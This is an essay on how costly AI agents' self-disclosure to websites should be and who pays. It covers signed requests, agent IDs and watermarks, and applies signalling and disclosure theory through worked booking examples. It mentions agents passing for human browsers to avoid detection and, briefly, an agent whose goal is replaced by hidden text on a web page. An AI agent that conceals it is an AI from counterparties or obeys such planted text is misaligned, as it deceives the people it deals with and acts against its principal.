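# How costly an AI agent's self-disclosure should be, and who should pay for it

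## What an AI agent can disclose and the costs involved

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Self-disclosure is the information that an agent, or whoever runs it, gives others about its identity, the origin of its output or its intentions. An agent can often visit a website, fill in a form or write an email without the other side learning that an AI did it. Engineers and researchers have proposed ways to change this, from signed web requests to registries of agents, and every proposal imposes costs on someone. How large those costs should be and who should bear them are open questions.

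A customer might ask an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel for under €600. The agent finds a good fare on a small travel website that neither it nor the customer has ever used. The site receives a request for a page, then a search, then an attempt to hold a seat. These could come from a real buyer's assistant, a rival's price scraper, or a program that holds seats to resell them. Cloudflare, a company whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, said in a 2026 announcement that a business in this position cannot reliably tell a customer's assistant from a bad actor, so it either locks everything down or accepts the risk. Cloudflare sells tools for this problem and has an interest in making it look urgent, but researchers had described it earlier. According to *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), the information people need to decide whether to deal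 with an AI system may not exist, or they may not have access to it.

### The parties

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a flight-booking website to distinguish agents from other software. An agent deals directly with the site, while a chatbot deals only with its user. The agent can also work from a loose request, such as one for a hotel somewhere central, where traditional software needs exact instructions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, turns similar ideas into a test, which the booking agent passes. A product must work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things outside the conversation, and cope with new tasks.

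The customer is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the agent, such as a start-up that sells a travel assistant by subscription. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economic study of agents in markets, uses "principal" for anyone who deploys an agent, which merges the two roles. Separating them is useful when discussing disclosure, because the start-up and the customer may have different things to hide and different amounts to lose. Usually a model developer is involved as well. Almost all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

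The travel site is a counterparty, meaning a person, website, firm or other agent that an agent deals with. So is the hotel clerk who later answers the agent's email. Each deals with an agent acting for a particular user, not with the start-up's agent in general. The start-up may run the same model for an honest holidaymaker and for a reseller, so Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for the model together with the memory, tools and history that belong to one user. A disclosure that names only the product doesn't tell the site which of the two customers sent the agent.

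### How much traffic comes from agents

*Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, 2026), Cloudflare's report on its own traffic data, puts the non-human share of internet traffic at more than 50%. Cloudflare's network serves more than a fifth of the web, so the sample is very large but still excludes most of the web. The share also depends on what is counted. A special report from Cloudflare on the first quarter of 2026 found a non-human majority among requests for HTML pages, which are only part of all traffic. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, gives Cloudflare's June figure as 57.5% of webpage requests and notes that no standard measure exists, with Cloudflare dating when bots overtook people to June 2026 and the French technology group Thales dating it to 2023.

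Agents that carry out tasks in a browser made up only about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which summarises a report by the security firm HUMAN Security. Crawlers that collect training data made up 68%, and scrapers nearly all the rest. The firm analysed more than a quadrillion online interactions from that year. But agent traffic is growing very fast. Osmonbekov cites HUMAN Security's estimate of a 7,851% rise in a year, and Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing in the magazine AI Frontiers, cite Cloudflare for a rise of more than 1,700% in agent requests. The gap between these figures suggests that they are imprecise. Such counts also miss many agents that pass for people, because detectors register only agents that identify themselves or match a known signature.

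Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agent products and found no documented default disclosure for 21 of them. Seven published stable names and network addresses that let a site recognise them. Six presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would.

### Three things to disclose

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that an agent send a few lines of text with each request to a website. One line names the agent system and its version. Another identifies the user it represents, possibly only as "anonymous", and a third states its purpose, such as personal use. A further line carries a token that links the agent to the customer's existing account. The travel site would then have statements about who is behind the agent and what it intends. Whether content came from an AI is a separate matter, which arises once the agent starts writing to people.

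The site can immediately check who is behind the agent if the agent's claim comes with proof. A name alone proves nothing, because any program can send the name of a well-known assistant. A cryptographic signature is better, because the site can check it against the operator's published public key. Of the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests this way. But the signature identifies the operator, and the site's owner may care more about who the customer is. Chan and colleagues point out that linking an agent to a legal person does not require making that person's name public. Hadfield and colleagues describe a registry that works much like the one for licence plates. The site sees a code that means little by itself, and asks the registry to trace it if the booking ends in fraud. A code of this kind, linked to checkable information about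 the agent or its principal, is an agent ID. The site can use it to confirm that someone is accountable for the agent, and can find out who that is later.

Suppose the agent emails the hotel to ask for a late check-in. The clerk cannot tell from reading the email whether a person wrote it. If the text carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector can find, a clerk with the detector can check at once. Finding a watermark is evidence that an AI wrote the email, but failing to find one is poor evidence that a person did, because many systems add no watermark and a determined user may be able to remove one.

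Intentions are the hardest to check. An agent may state that it wants one seat for personal use, but the site can tell whether this was true only when the customer pays and flies, or when the hold lapses along with forty similar ones. The site can never test some statements of purpose. *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, describes a label proposed by Cloudflare that lets an operator state what it will do with the pages it reads. At the strictest level, the operator promises to store and reuse nothing. The site could discover that the promise was false if copied text turned up in public, but not if a rival kept a fare list on a private server.

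Better identification does not close this gap. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that authentication establishes who is connected but not what that party will do next. An agent with perfect credentials can depart from its instructions a moment later, for instance because hidden text on a web page replaces its goal. A statement of intent can therefore turn out false even though nobody lied, which makes false statements harder to punish.

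### Five costs

People who call disclosure "costly" may mean any of five things. One is the production cost, which is what an honest disclosure takes in money, computing, quality or effort. For the start-up, adding a name to each request costs almost nothing. Adding proof costs more, because the start-up has to manage signing keys, maintain a published range of network addresses, or register with an organisation that will vouch for it.

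The disclosure penalty is what an agent or its principal loses when others learn that an AI is involved. If the travel site turns away every visitor that identifies itself as a program, the customer loses the fare. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) found that about one in five popular sites refused a declared AI agent, and that travel sites were among those that refused any visitor using the name of an automated program. Proof of identity reduces the penalty. Anthropic's verified page-fetching program reached 77% of the pages that had refused an unverified program using the same name. The customer may also lose some privacy if the disclosure names them along with the agent. A well-designed agent ID can avoid this by revealing that the agent is an AI without identifying the customer.

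The cost of lying is the expected loss from making a false disclosure, roughly the chance of exposure multiplied by the damage it would do. A reseller whose agent poses as a holidaymaker's assistant risks little if it can return tomorrow under another name, but more if it has a reputation to lose. Lee and Becker say that Cloudflare will withdraw "Verified" status from an operator's bot for abusing the content-use labels, and they describe losing trusted status across more than 20% of web domains as a real deterrent.

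The burden of checking falls first on the travel site. Verifying a signature is quick, but querying a registry or asking for more evidence takes time, and the customer may go elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues would let the counterparty choose whether to ignore identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular facts, such as the agent's authority to spend. They also warn that identity systems create friction for people who don't use an agent and have to prove it.

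Staying hidden also has a cost, which is the expense of passing for a person plus the expected loss from discovery. The expected loss depends on detectability, the chance that others recognise an undisclosed agent as an AI or trace it to its principal. The expense of passing is close to zero for many agents. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, observes that many of them run in a Chromium-based browser, so a site cannot tell them from people by browser name and network address. Passing is harder for simpler programs. Chen and colleagues found that about a tenth of sites refused a program that claimed to be Chrome without running a full browser.

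### What happens when one cost rises

Some invented figures show the trade-off between these costs. Suppose the booking is worth €10 more to the customer than its price, and the start-up configures the agent to do whatever leaves the customer better off. Declaring that it is an AI costs €0.10, and one site in five refuses a declared agent. Passing for a person costs €0.50, and sites catch and refuse one hidden agent in twenty.

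| Situation | Average gain if the agent declares | Average gain if it passes for a person | Better for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €7.90 | €9.00 | Passing for a person |
| Sites catch three hidden agents in ten | €7.90 | €6.50 | Declaring |
| Sites catch three in ten, and half of all sites refuse declared agents | €4.90 | €6.50 | Passing for a person |
| Sites catch three in ten, and declaring costs €3 | €5.00 | €6.50 | Passing for a person |

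Agents declare themselves more often when hiding is harder, and less often when declaring costs more or sites refuse more of the agents that do it. A travel site that responds to abusive bots by turning away every agent that declares itself may end up with fewer declarations and just as many bots.

The costs in the table don't deter the reseller from declaring falsely. If it earns €8 from each seat it holds by claiming personal use, lying is profitable, because its false statement costs the same €0.10 as the customer's true one. The site could demand a bond, money that an operator deposits in advance, gets back after good conduct and forfeits after proven misconduct. If the bond is €20 and the site proves half of such lies, the reseller loses €10 on average to gain €8, so it stops lying. The honest customer pays only for having the money tied up, as long as the site accuses nobody wrongly.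 The result is a separating outcome, a stable situation in which honest and dishonest parties behave differently, so others can tell them apart.

An agent's disclosure stays credible only while somebody checks it. If an investigation costs a booking site €1 per booking and protects only €0.80 of profit, the site won't investigate, and a reseller's false claim will then work as well as a real customer's.

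### Who could pay

The model developer could pay to build watermarks or signing into its systems. The deployer could also pay, and in the example it would register its agents and look after the keys. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally leave it to those businesses to tell people about the AI, which moves the cost to the deployer. The user, here the same person as the principal, could pay a higher subscription or give up some privacy. The counterparty could pay for checking; it already pays to serve visits that never lead to a sale. The public could fund a registry or a regulator, and people are also inconvenienced when they have to prove that they are human.

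The party that pays the bill may not be the one that ultimately bears the cost. If the start-up spends ten cents per booking on signed requests and raises its subscription price to match, the customer bears the cost. If competition keeps the subscription price down, the start-up's owners bear it. Economists call the way a cost is shared after prices adjust its incidence.

Refusing an agent also causes losses, and these fall on more than one party. Galilee, Papper and Galloni argue in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that an agent has a paying person behind it, so a site that blocks the agent blocks a customer. When the travel site refuses the booking, the customer loses a good fare and the site loses a sale. Other losses fall on people who never appear as identified customers. Lee and Becker concede that a system in which trust passes from known operator to known operator may not extend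 beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

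## Whether an honest signal has to be expensive

An honest signal can be free if a dishonest one costs enough, although for some kinds of claim there is no way to make lying costly. The €20 bond in the booking example stopped a reseller from lying and cost the honest customer very little. Two famous theories, one from economics and one from biology, seem to imply that people should believe a signal only if it is expensive to send, so an AI agent would have to use up money, computing or time to make even a true disclosure credible. Biologists have since shown that this reading of the theories is wrong.

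### Education as a signal

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. The employer can see how much education they have, which the applicants choose. In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in effort as well as money, and the more productive workers ½. Education does not make either group more productive.

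Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore produces a separating outcome, in which only the more productive workers get the education and the employer later finds that the rule works.

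The education threshold may be higher than it needs to be. The more productive workers pay 0.55 if the threshold is 1.1 and 0.95 if it is 1.9, but the employer learns the same thing either way. Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. If the two groups are equally large and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education.

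In Spence's model, education works as a signal only because it costs more for less productive workers than for more productive ones. Spence showed that if it cost both groups the same, everyone might still get it to avoid the lowest wage, and the employer would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was.

His algebra also shows how a signal can be cheap. The threshold only has to be high enough that a less productive worker would spend more than the 1 he stands to gain. If each unit of education cost productive workers a hundredth of what it costs the others, they could reach that threshold for about 0.01. The larger cost deters less productive workers from acquiring the signal, so nobody pays it.

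Spence was writing about job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and he treated signalling costs as a substitute for one. A company that runs thousands of agents a day can build that reputation.

### The handicap principle

In biology the idea began with the peacock, whose tail makes it easier for predators to see and may make escape harder. *Mate Selection* (Zahavi, 1975) proposed that peahens prefer long tails because they are a handicap. A male that has survived with one has passed a test that a weaker male would have failed, so weaker males cannot bluff. Zahavi conceded that a peahen would do better with an equally good male that lacked the handicap, so he had to assume that she finds it harder to judge quality without the tail.

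Many biologists doubted this until Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, modelled it mathematically. In his model, each male has a quality q that females cannot see, and chooses a level of advertising a, from which females infer a quality p. In his worked example, a male's fitness is p<sup>r</sup>q<sup>a</sup>, where q<sup>a</sup> is his chance of survival, p<sup>r</sup> is the number of mates he attracts, and r reflects how choosy the females are. Suppose two males have survival chances of 0.8 and 0.5 at an advertising level of 1. If both go to level 2, the first male's chance falls by a fifth, to 0.64, and the second male's falls by half, to 0.25. Because extra advertising reduces the better male's survival by a smaller proportion, he can advertise more, and females can rely on advertising as a guide to quality.

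Grafen concluded that stable signals of this kind must be honest, costly, and costlier for worse males. He wrote that "only costs enforce honesty" and that such signalling necessarily involves waste. In his example, each male has to advertise enough to stand out from a slightly worse one, so the good males' costs depend on how bad the worst male is and grow without limit as that male's viability approaches zero. If disclosure by AI agents worked this way, every new class of bad operator would force reliable operators to spend more to prove their reliability.

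*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) describes how Grafen's paper turned a disputed idea into a textbook principle, and argues that his equations never supported it. The equations concern marginal cost, the extra cost to a male of exaggerating a little, and do not determine an honest male's total cost. That total came out positive because Grafen also assumed that the worst male has zero cost. Penn and Számadó add that the model is nearly identical to Spence's, in which the difference in costs between groups keeps the signal honest.

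Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a cost. Grafen discussed an earlier model of animal fights in which a threat costs nothing to make, but a weak animal that poses as strong gets attacked. He counted the attack as a cost of the signal. For the operator of an AI agent, however, a penalty for lying is very different from a production cost. The operator would pay the production cost with every disclosure, but the penalty only if it lied or someone wrongly accused it of lying.

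### The cost of exaggerating

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, separated these costs formally. A sender has true quality q and claims to have quality q′. A receiver who believes the claim responds with r(q′), the best response to a sender of that quality. The sender's payoff is

H(q, r(q′)) − D(q, q′)

where H is the benefit of the response and D is the cost of claiming q′ when the truth is q. Signals are honest when every sender does best by claiming its true quality. Rearranged, the condition for this is

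D(q, q′) − D(q, q) ≥ H(q, r(q′)) − H(q, r(q))

for every false claim q′. The left side is the extra cost of the false claim and the right side is the extra benefit. The cost of telling the truth, D(q, q), enters only as the baseline for the comparison, and it can be zero.

Their toy cost function makes the point in the simplest way. Any claim up to the sender's true quality is free, and any claim above it is ruinous:

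D(q, s) = 0 if s ≤ q, and ∞ if s > q

where s is the quality claimed. On a ten-point scale, a sender of quality 6 could claim 5 for nothing but would get a worse response. Claiming 7 would destroy it. It claims 6, the receiver learns the truth, and nobody pays anything.

Real penalties are not infinite, and Lachmann and colleagues show that they need not be. With a smooth cost function, the cost must rise as fast as the benefit at the point where a sender starts to exaggerate. An honest sender's total cost is the sum of the small increases from the bottom of the scale up to its true quality. Those increases can be close to zero almost all the way, as long as the cost rises sharply just before the truth. Lachmann and colleagues built such a function for Grafen's model, and honest males incurred a cost of less than 0.01 in the model's units and still had no reason to exaggerate.

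This result shows that honest signals can have a low cost, but not that such signals will be common. The result requires a cost that changes abruptly at each sender's true value. A chick that begs loudly, however, may attract a predator whether it is hungry or not, and when the cost depends only on the noise, the models predict that honest begging will be expensive.

### Peacocks and sparrows

Sparrows treat the size of a male's black bib as a sign of fighting ability, though a large bib takes almost nothing to grow. Lachmann and colleagues ask why sparrows can rely on a signal so easy to produce when peahens apparently cannot. They argue that it depends on whether the receiver can verify the signal. A sparrow that doubts a rival's bib can come closer or start a fight, and birds attack those whose bibs exaggerate their strength. A peahen learns about a male's genes only through her offspring,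 long after mating, when she can no longer identify and punish a cheat. Growing the train must therefore be burdensome enough to deter cheating. Lachmann and colleagues present both birds as idealised cases, and even the peacock may not fit this explanation well. A later review by Számadó and other biologists cites findings that the train does not hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster.

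*Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) reaches a similar result for job markets. It extends Spence's model to firms that can partly judge workers directly, some firms better than others. Some able workers then skip the costly education, and the better-informed firms hire them.

Penalties that receivers impose have another advantage over production costs, which is that the sender can't lower them by finding a cheaper way to make the signal. When the cost lies in making the signal, senders look for such savings, and the signal may stop working. An AI operator would have the same incentive with any disclosure that was credible only because it used a lot of computing.

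Such a penalty can also apply to a whole statement. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man asking a relative for food in a language of six words, "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". If "two" cost enough to stop someone who needs one goat from asking for two, it would cost too much for anyone who wanted two apples. Keeping all nine requests both honest and affordable requires setting a cost for each complete request rather than for each word. An agent's disclosure also combines parts, such as an operator, a customer and a purpose. A false claim of personal use does more harm when it covers forty seats than when it covers one.

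A penalty for false claims only needs to deter the ones that benefit the person making them. A used-car dealer who says that a car gets 30 miles per gallon when it gets 20 may end up in court, but a dealer who says that it gets 10 will probably hear no complaint.

Lachmann and colleagues also warn that steep penalties make misreadings more harmful. A sparrow reacts to the bib it thinks it sees on a rival, so if sparrows often misjudge bibs, honest birds end up in damaging fights. In the model without errors, receivers punish only exaggeration, and honest signals have no cost. With random errors of perception, receivers sometimes punish honest senders by mistake, so honesty has a cost again. Disclosures that carry heavy penalties therefore need to be precise. A travel site is less likely to misread a signed statement in a fixed format than a sentence in an email.

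### The handicap principle's critics and defenders

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) gives a general proof that the cost of the signal to honest senders has no bearing on whether honesty is stable. That cost can be positive, zero or negative, where a negative cost means that the signal benefits the sender whatever the receiver does. Earlier models found positive costs because they were built on the assumptions that stronger signals always cost more and that signalling costs the lowest-quality senders nothing. The proof describes honest outcomes and what happens very close to them. It does not establish that senders and receivers will reach an honest outcome, and dishonest outcomes can be stable too.

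An experiment with people supports the theory. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) paired players at random and gave one of each pair, the sender, a high or low quality that the other could not see. The sender asked for a resource with a strong or a weak signal, and the partner granted or refused it. The researchers separately varied whether the strong signal cost high-quality players something, cost them nothing or earned them a payment, and whether switching to it made no difference to the sender, hurt all senders equally or hurt low-quality senders more. Players were honest when exaggerating hurt low-quality senders more, even if the strong signal earned high-quality players a payment. Making the strong signal costly without that difference did not produce honesty. But the researchers set the payoffs themselves, and a website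 that wants liars to lose more has to find a way to impose that loss.

In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026) use these results to restate the whole subject as signalling trade-off theory, and they want biologists to drop the term "costly signalling" along with the handicap principle. Under their theory, signals are honest when senders of different quality face different trade-offs, meaning that the same increase in signalling benefits a high-quality sender more, on balance, than a low-quality one. The theory also predicts dishonesty wherever honest and dishonest senders face the same trade-off. For example, an animal close to death may do best by exaggerating because it has little future to protect.

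Biernaskie and colleagues, whom the 2026 paper quotes, defend the older theory. They hold that it was always about "the potential cost of faking" and that it covers signals that cost honest senders almost nothing. If they are right, the 2026 paper mostly changes the vocabulary. But the critics are right that Zahavi and Grafen claimed more than this, and a website that followed those claims would charge honest agents for no benefit.

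The case for costly signals is stronger where nobody can check the claim. A penalty for lying deters nobody if lies are never discovered, so only the cost of producing the signal can separate honest senders from dishonest ones. Lachmann and colleagues accept this, and expect people to use costly signals in one-off dealings, for claims that cannot be verified, and when the gain from deceit exceeds the expected punishment. AI agents often meet all three conditions, for instance when an unfamiliar operator promises not to store any of the fares it reads.

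The signal would still have to cost honest operators less to produce. An account with years of ordinary bookings might meet this test, because a real traveller builds one up by travelling, while a reseller would have to buy trips that nobody wants. A computing puzzle would not, because solving it takes the same electricity for everyone. Even the account only shows what sort of customer is probably behind the agent, not that this particular promise is true, because a customer with a long record can break an untestable promise without putting the record at risk.

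### A flat fee and a penalty for false claims

Suppose an honest agent gains €5 when a website trusts it, and a fraudulent agent gains €50. The site could charge every agent a flat fee to be treated as trusted. The fee has to exceed €50 to deter the fraudster, but the honest agent leaves once it exceeds €5. A fee in between, such as €10, has the worst effect, because only fraudsters will pay it, and a site that takes payment as a sign of good faith will trust only them.

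This is worse than the case that worried Spence, in which the signal costs both groups the same and benefits them equally, because here the dishonest side gains more. A signal that costs everyone the same can still separate honest senders from dishonest ones if the honest ones gain more. Begging by chicks can be honest for this reason, since a hungry chick benefits more from a meal than a full one does. With fraud, the dishonest sender usually gains more.

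Disclosure separates honest agents from fraudsters only if it costs honest agents less than they gain from it and costs fraudsters more than they gain. In this example the fraudster gains ten times as much, so a false claim has to cost more than ten times as much as a true one, which rules out a flat fee.

Now suppose that disclosure is free but that anyone found to have made a false claim pays €100. Investigators catch 60% of liars and wrongly punish 2% of honest agents. Lying then costs €60 on average, so the fraudster would lose €10 overall and stays away. Honest disclosure costs €2 on average, a thirtieth as much, which leaves the honest agent with a gain of €3.

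Any penalty between about €83 and €250 would work here, not just €100. The lower limit is the fraudster's gain divided by the share of liars caught, and the upper limit is the honest agent's gain divided by the share of honest agents wrongly punished. The table shows how this range changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Penalty must be above | Penalty must be below | Can a penalty work? |
|---|---|---|---|
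| Starting point | €83 | €250 | Yes |
| Investigators catch only 10% of liars | €500 | €250 | No |
| Stricter rules catch 80% of liars but punish 9% of honest agents | €63 | €56 | No |
| The fraud is worth €200 | €333 | €250 | No |
| Appeals clear half of the wrongly accused and a tenth of the liars caught | €93 | €500 | Yes |

A higher penalty can make up for weak detection only to a point. If investigators wrongly accuse 2% of honest agents, they have to catch more than 20% of liars, or any penalty that deters the fraudster will also drive out the honest agent. The stricter rules in the table catch more liars, but they don't help because they also accuse many more honest agents. For disclosure by AI agents, reducing false accusations may therefore help more than raising fines. A site can also make fraud less profitable, for example by limiting how many seats a newly trusted agent can hold.

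The example assumes that the fraudster keeps the €50 even when caught. If the site catches the fraud in time to cancel the bookings, the fraudster expects to make only €20, and a penalty of about €34 is enough to deter them. The example also assumes that an agent gains nothing by staying silent. If the honest agent could get €3 without disclosing anything, disclosure would add only €2, which the risk of wrongful punishment would cancel out. Fines for silence could change that comparison.

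### When the penalty hits the wrong agent

The average cost is €2, but the losses fall unevenly. Of every 50 honest agents, 49 pay nothing and one pays €100, which is twenty times what it gained. A large operator can treat this as a routine expense, but a person with one agent may decide not to take the risk, even though the average looks favourable.

When the penalty works as intended, no fraudster makes a false claim, so only innocent agents pay it. In each round of disclosures, 20 of 1,000 honest agents would pay a total of €2,000. Unlike the cost of education in Spence's model, this money isn't used up, and whoever collects it could return some of it to agents that win an appeal. Letting the accuser keep it would reward false accusations.

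Expulsion is harsher than it may seem, because an honest agent risks a wrongful ban every time it makes a disclosure. If a site bans an agent after one finding against it, and wrongly finds against honest agents in 2% of disclosures, an honest agent will last 50 disclosures on average, or about five weeks at ten bookings a week. The error rate rises further if the site also punishes honest customers for their agents' malfunctions.

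Someone also has to keep imposing the penalty. Lachmann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explain why receivers would keep punishing liars when doing so is costly. This problem grows as deterrence succeeds, because investigators who find hardly any real liars may decide they can stop looking.

The last assumption is that the fraudster can pay. Suppose it has only €30 that anyone can seize. Its expected loss is then 60% of €30, or €18, so lying leaves it €32 ahead on average. Raising the official penalty to €1,000 doesn't change this, but it raises the average cost to an honest agent with money from €2 to €20. The honest agent then drops out, while the fraudster stays. A fraudster that can vanish and return under a new name is in the same position as one with no money. Like the dying animal, both have little to lose by lying.

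A site can require a bond before it trusts an agent, or accept only agents that a solvent company agrees to guarantee. In this example, the bond or guarantee would have to cover at least €84. An honest newcomer may be as short of money as the fraudster, so either rule will turn away some agents the site wanted to admit.

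## What silence tells others when disclosure is voluntary

A penalty for false claims has no effect on an agent that makes no claim, so the travel site has to decide what to infer from silence. In 1981 two economists showed that silence can reveal as much as full disclosure, in which case a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary. Their argument assumes that receivers can verify what the sender discloses, that disclosing it is free, that everyone knows the sender has the information, and that receivers are suspicious of silence. Each of these assumptions often fails for AI agents.

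### How silence can give a sender away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box. It can say as little as it likes but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty. Buyers assume the lowest number that fits the label, so the seller does best by stating the true number, even when it is low.

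The same thing happens step by step when there are many senders. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, use the example of students whose grade averages are evenly spread between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, anyone who sees no grade will expect 2.9, the average of the rest. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing theirs. Once they do, people expect a silent student to have a 2.45, so students above 2.45 have a reason to reveal their grades too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by revealing.

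Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is bad for the product, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism." The result requires the buyer to know that the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, say three out of ten. The salesman reports the best three, and the buyer assumes that the other seven are no better than the weakest of those. A site that reads only three lines about an agent should make the same assumption about what the agent left out, unless the site chooses the lines.

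The argument fails for claims that nobody can check. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. Bad doctors can say it as easily as good ones, so patients learn nothing when a doctor doesn't say it. An agent's promise to store no fares is also hard to check. Grossman's solution was a warranty. Car buyers cannot easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, and a seller who offers less than full cover against breakdowns gives them a reason to doubt the car. The start-up could offer to pay the travel site if copied fares appear elsewhere. But Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, whereas copied fares could have come from somebody else's agent.

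### When disclosure costs something

Even a small cost stops the unravelling before it reaches the worst senders. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia a year later both studied this case. In the version that Smith teaches, each sender has a quality x, and receivers pay what they believe that quality to be. Disclosure costs c. The sender who is just willing to disclose has quality T, where

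T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

A sender whose quality is exactly at the disclosure threshold T keeps T − c after paying the cost c to disclose. If it stays silent, it gets the average quality of all senders at or below T. These two payoffs are equal at the threshold. If quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average is T/2, so T − c = T/2 and T = 2c.

When disclosure costs 0.1, the lowest fifth of senders stay silent. Receivers treat silence as a quality of 0.1, the average of everyone between 0 and 0.2. A sender of quality 0.19 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with only 0.09, while a sender of quality 0.21 discloses because it would keep 0.11.

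| Cost of disclosing | Share of senders who stay silent | Quality that receivers infer from silence | Spending on disclosure, averaged over all senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.40 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

Senders as a group gain nothing by paying to disclose, because receivers pay 0.5 on average whether or not anyone discloses. At a cost of 0.1, a sender of quality 0.4 discloses and keeps 0.3. It would have received 0.5 if nobody had disclosed, but because better senders disclose, receivers pay less to those who stay silent. Only senders of quality above 0.6 do better than they would if nobody disclosed. Jovanovic concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is good for society, and that the government should subsidise sales without disclosure. He warned that the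 result seems to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that nobody can lie.

This model assumes that every sender faces the same cost, an assumption Smith notes economists often criticise. It fits AI operators badly because managing signing keys costs much less per booking for a company with a million customers than for a start-up with a hundred. The silent agents will then include honest ones from small operators, and a site that takes silence as a sign of low quality will misjudge them.

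Receivers don't always benefit when disclosure gets cheaper. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) found that when senders also choose what evidence to gather, the receiver is better off if certifying that evidence costs something. Adding a sender can also leave the receiver worse off. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that when disclosure is costly, senders may reveal less because they expect others to reveal more. A travel site that asks both the start-up and the model developer about an agent could have this problem.

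### When some senders have nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news when disclosing it would not affect their company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news.

Suppose that disclosure is free, quality is again evenly spread between 0 and 1, and 25 of 100 senders have no evidence of their quality. Of the other 75, the 25 with a quality below one third stay silent. Those 25 average one sixth and the 25 without evidence average one half, so receivers treat silence as a sign of one-third quality. Nobody below that level gains by disclosing. In general, if a share p of senders has no evidence, the threshold for disclosing in Smith's version of Dye's model is √p/(1 + √p). Even if only 1%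 have no evidence, the lowest 9% of the others stay silent, because receivers can't tell the two groups apart.

Hardly any of the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed sign their requests, so an unsigned request could easily come from an honest operator that has never set up signing. If signing were free and simple, fewer honest operators would leave their requests unsigned, and sites could reasonably become more suspicious of unsigned requests. Giving honest agents the means to identify themselves therefore puts pressure on the others to do the same, even without a legal duty.

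Managers also publicly forecast bad news more often than these models can explain, according to research Smith cites. Smith suggests that some want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. A large AI operator might disclose unwelcome facts for the same reasons, but an operator that can return under a new name has little reason to.

### When receivers are not suspicious enough

People in experiments tend to be too trusting when others withhold information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information could reveal it or say nothing. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

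A minority of trusting receivers is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose disclosure is free and everyone knows that senders have evidence, but one receiver in four treats a silent sender as average. The lowest fifth of senders will then stay silent, the same share as with a disclosure cost of 0.1.

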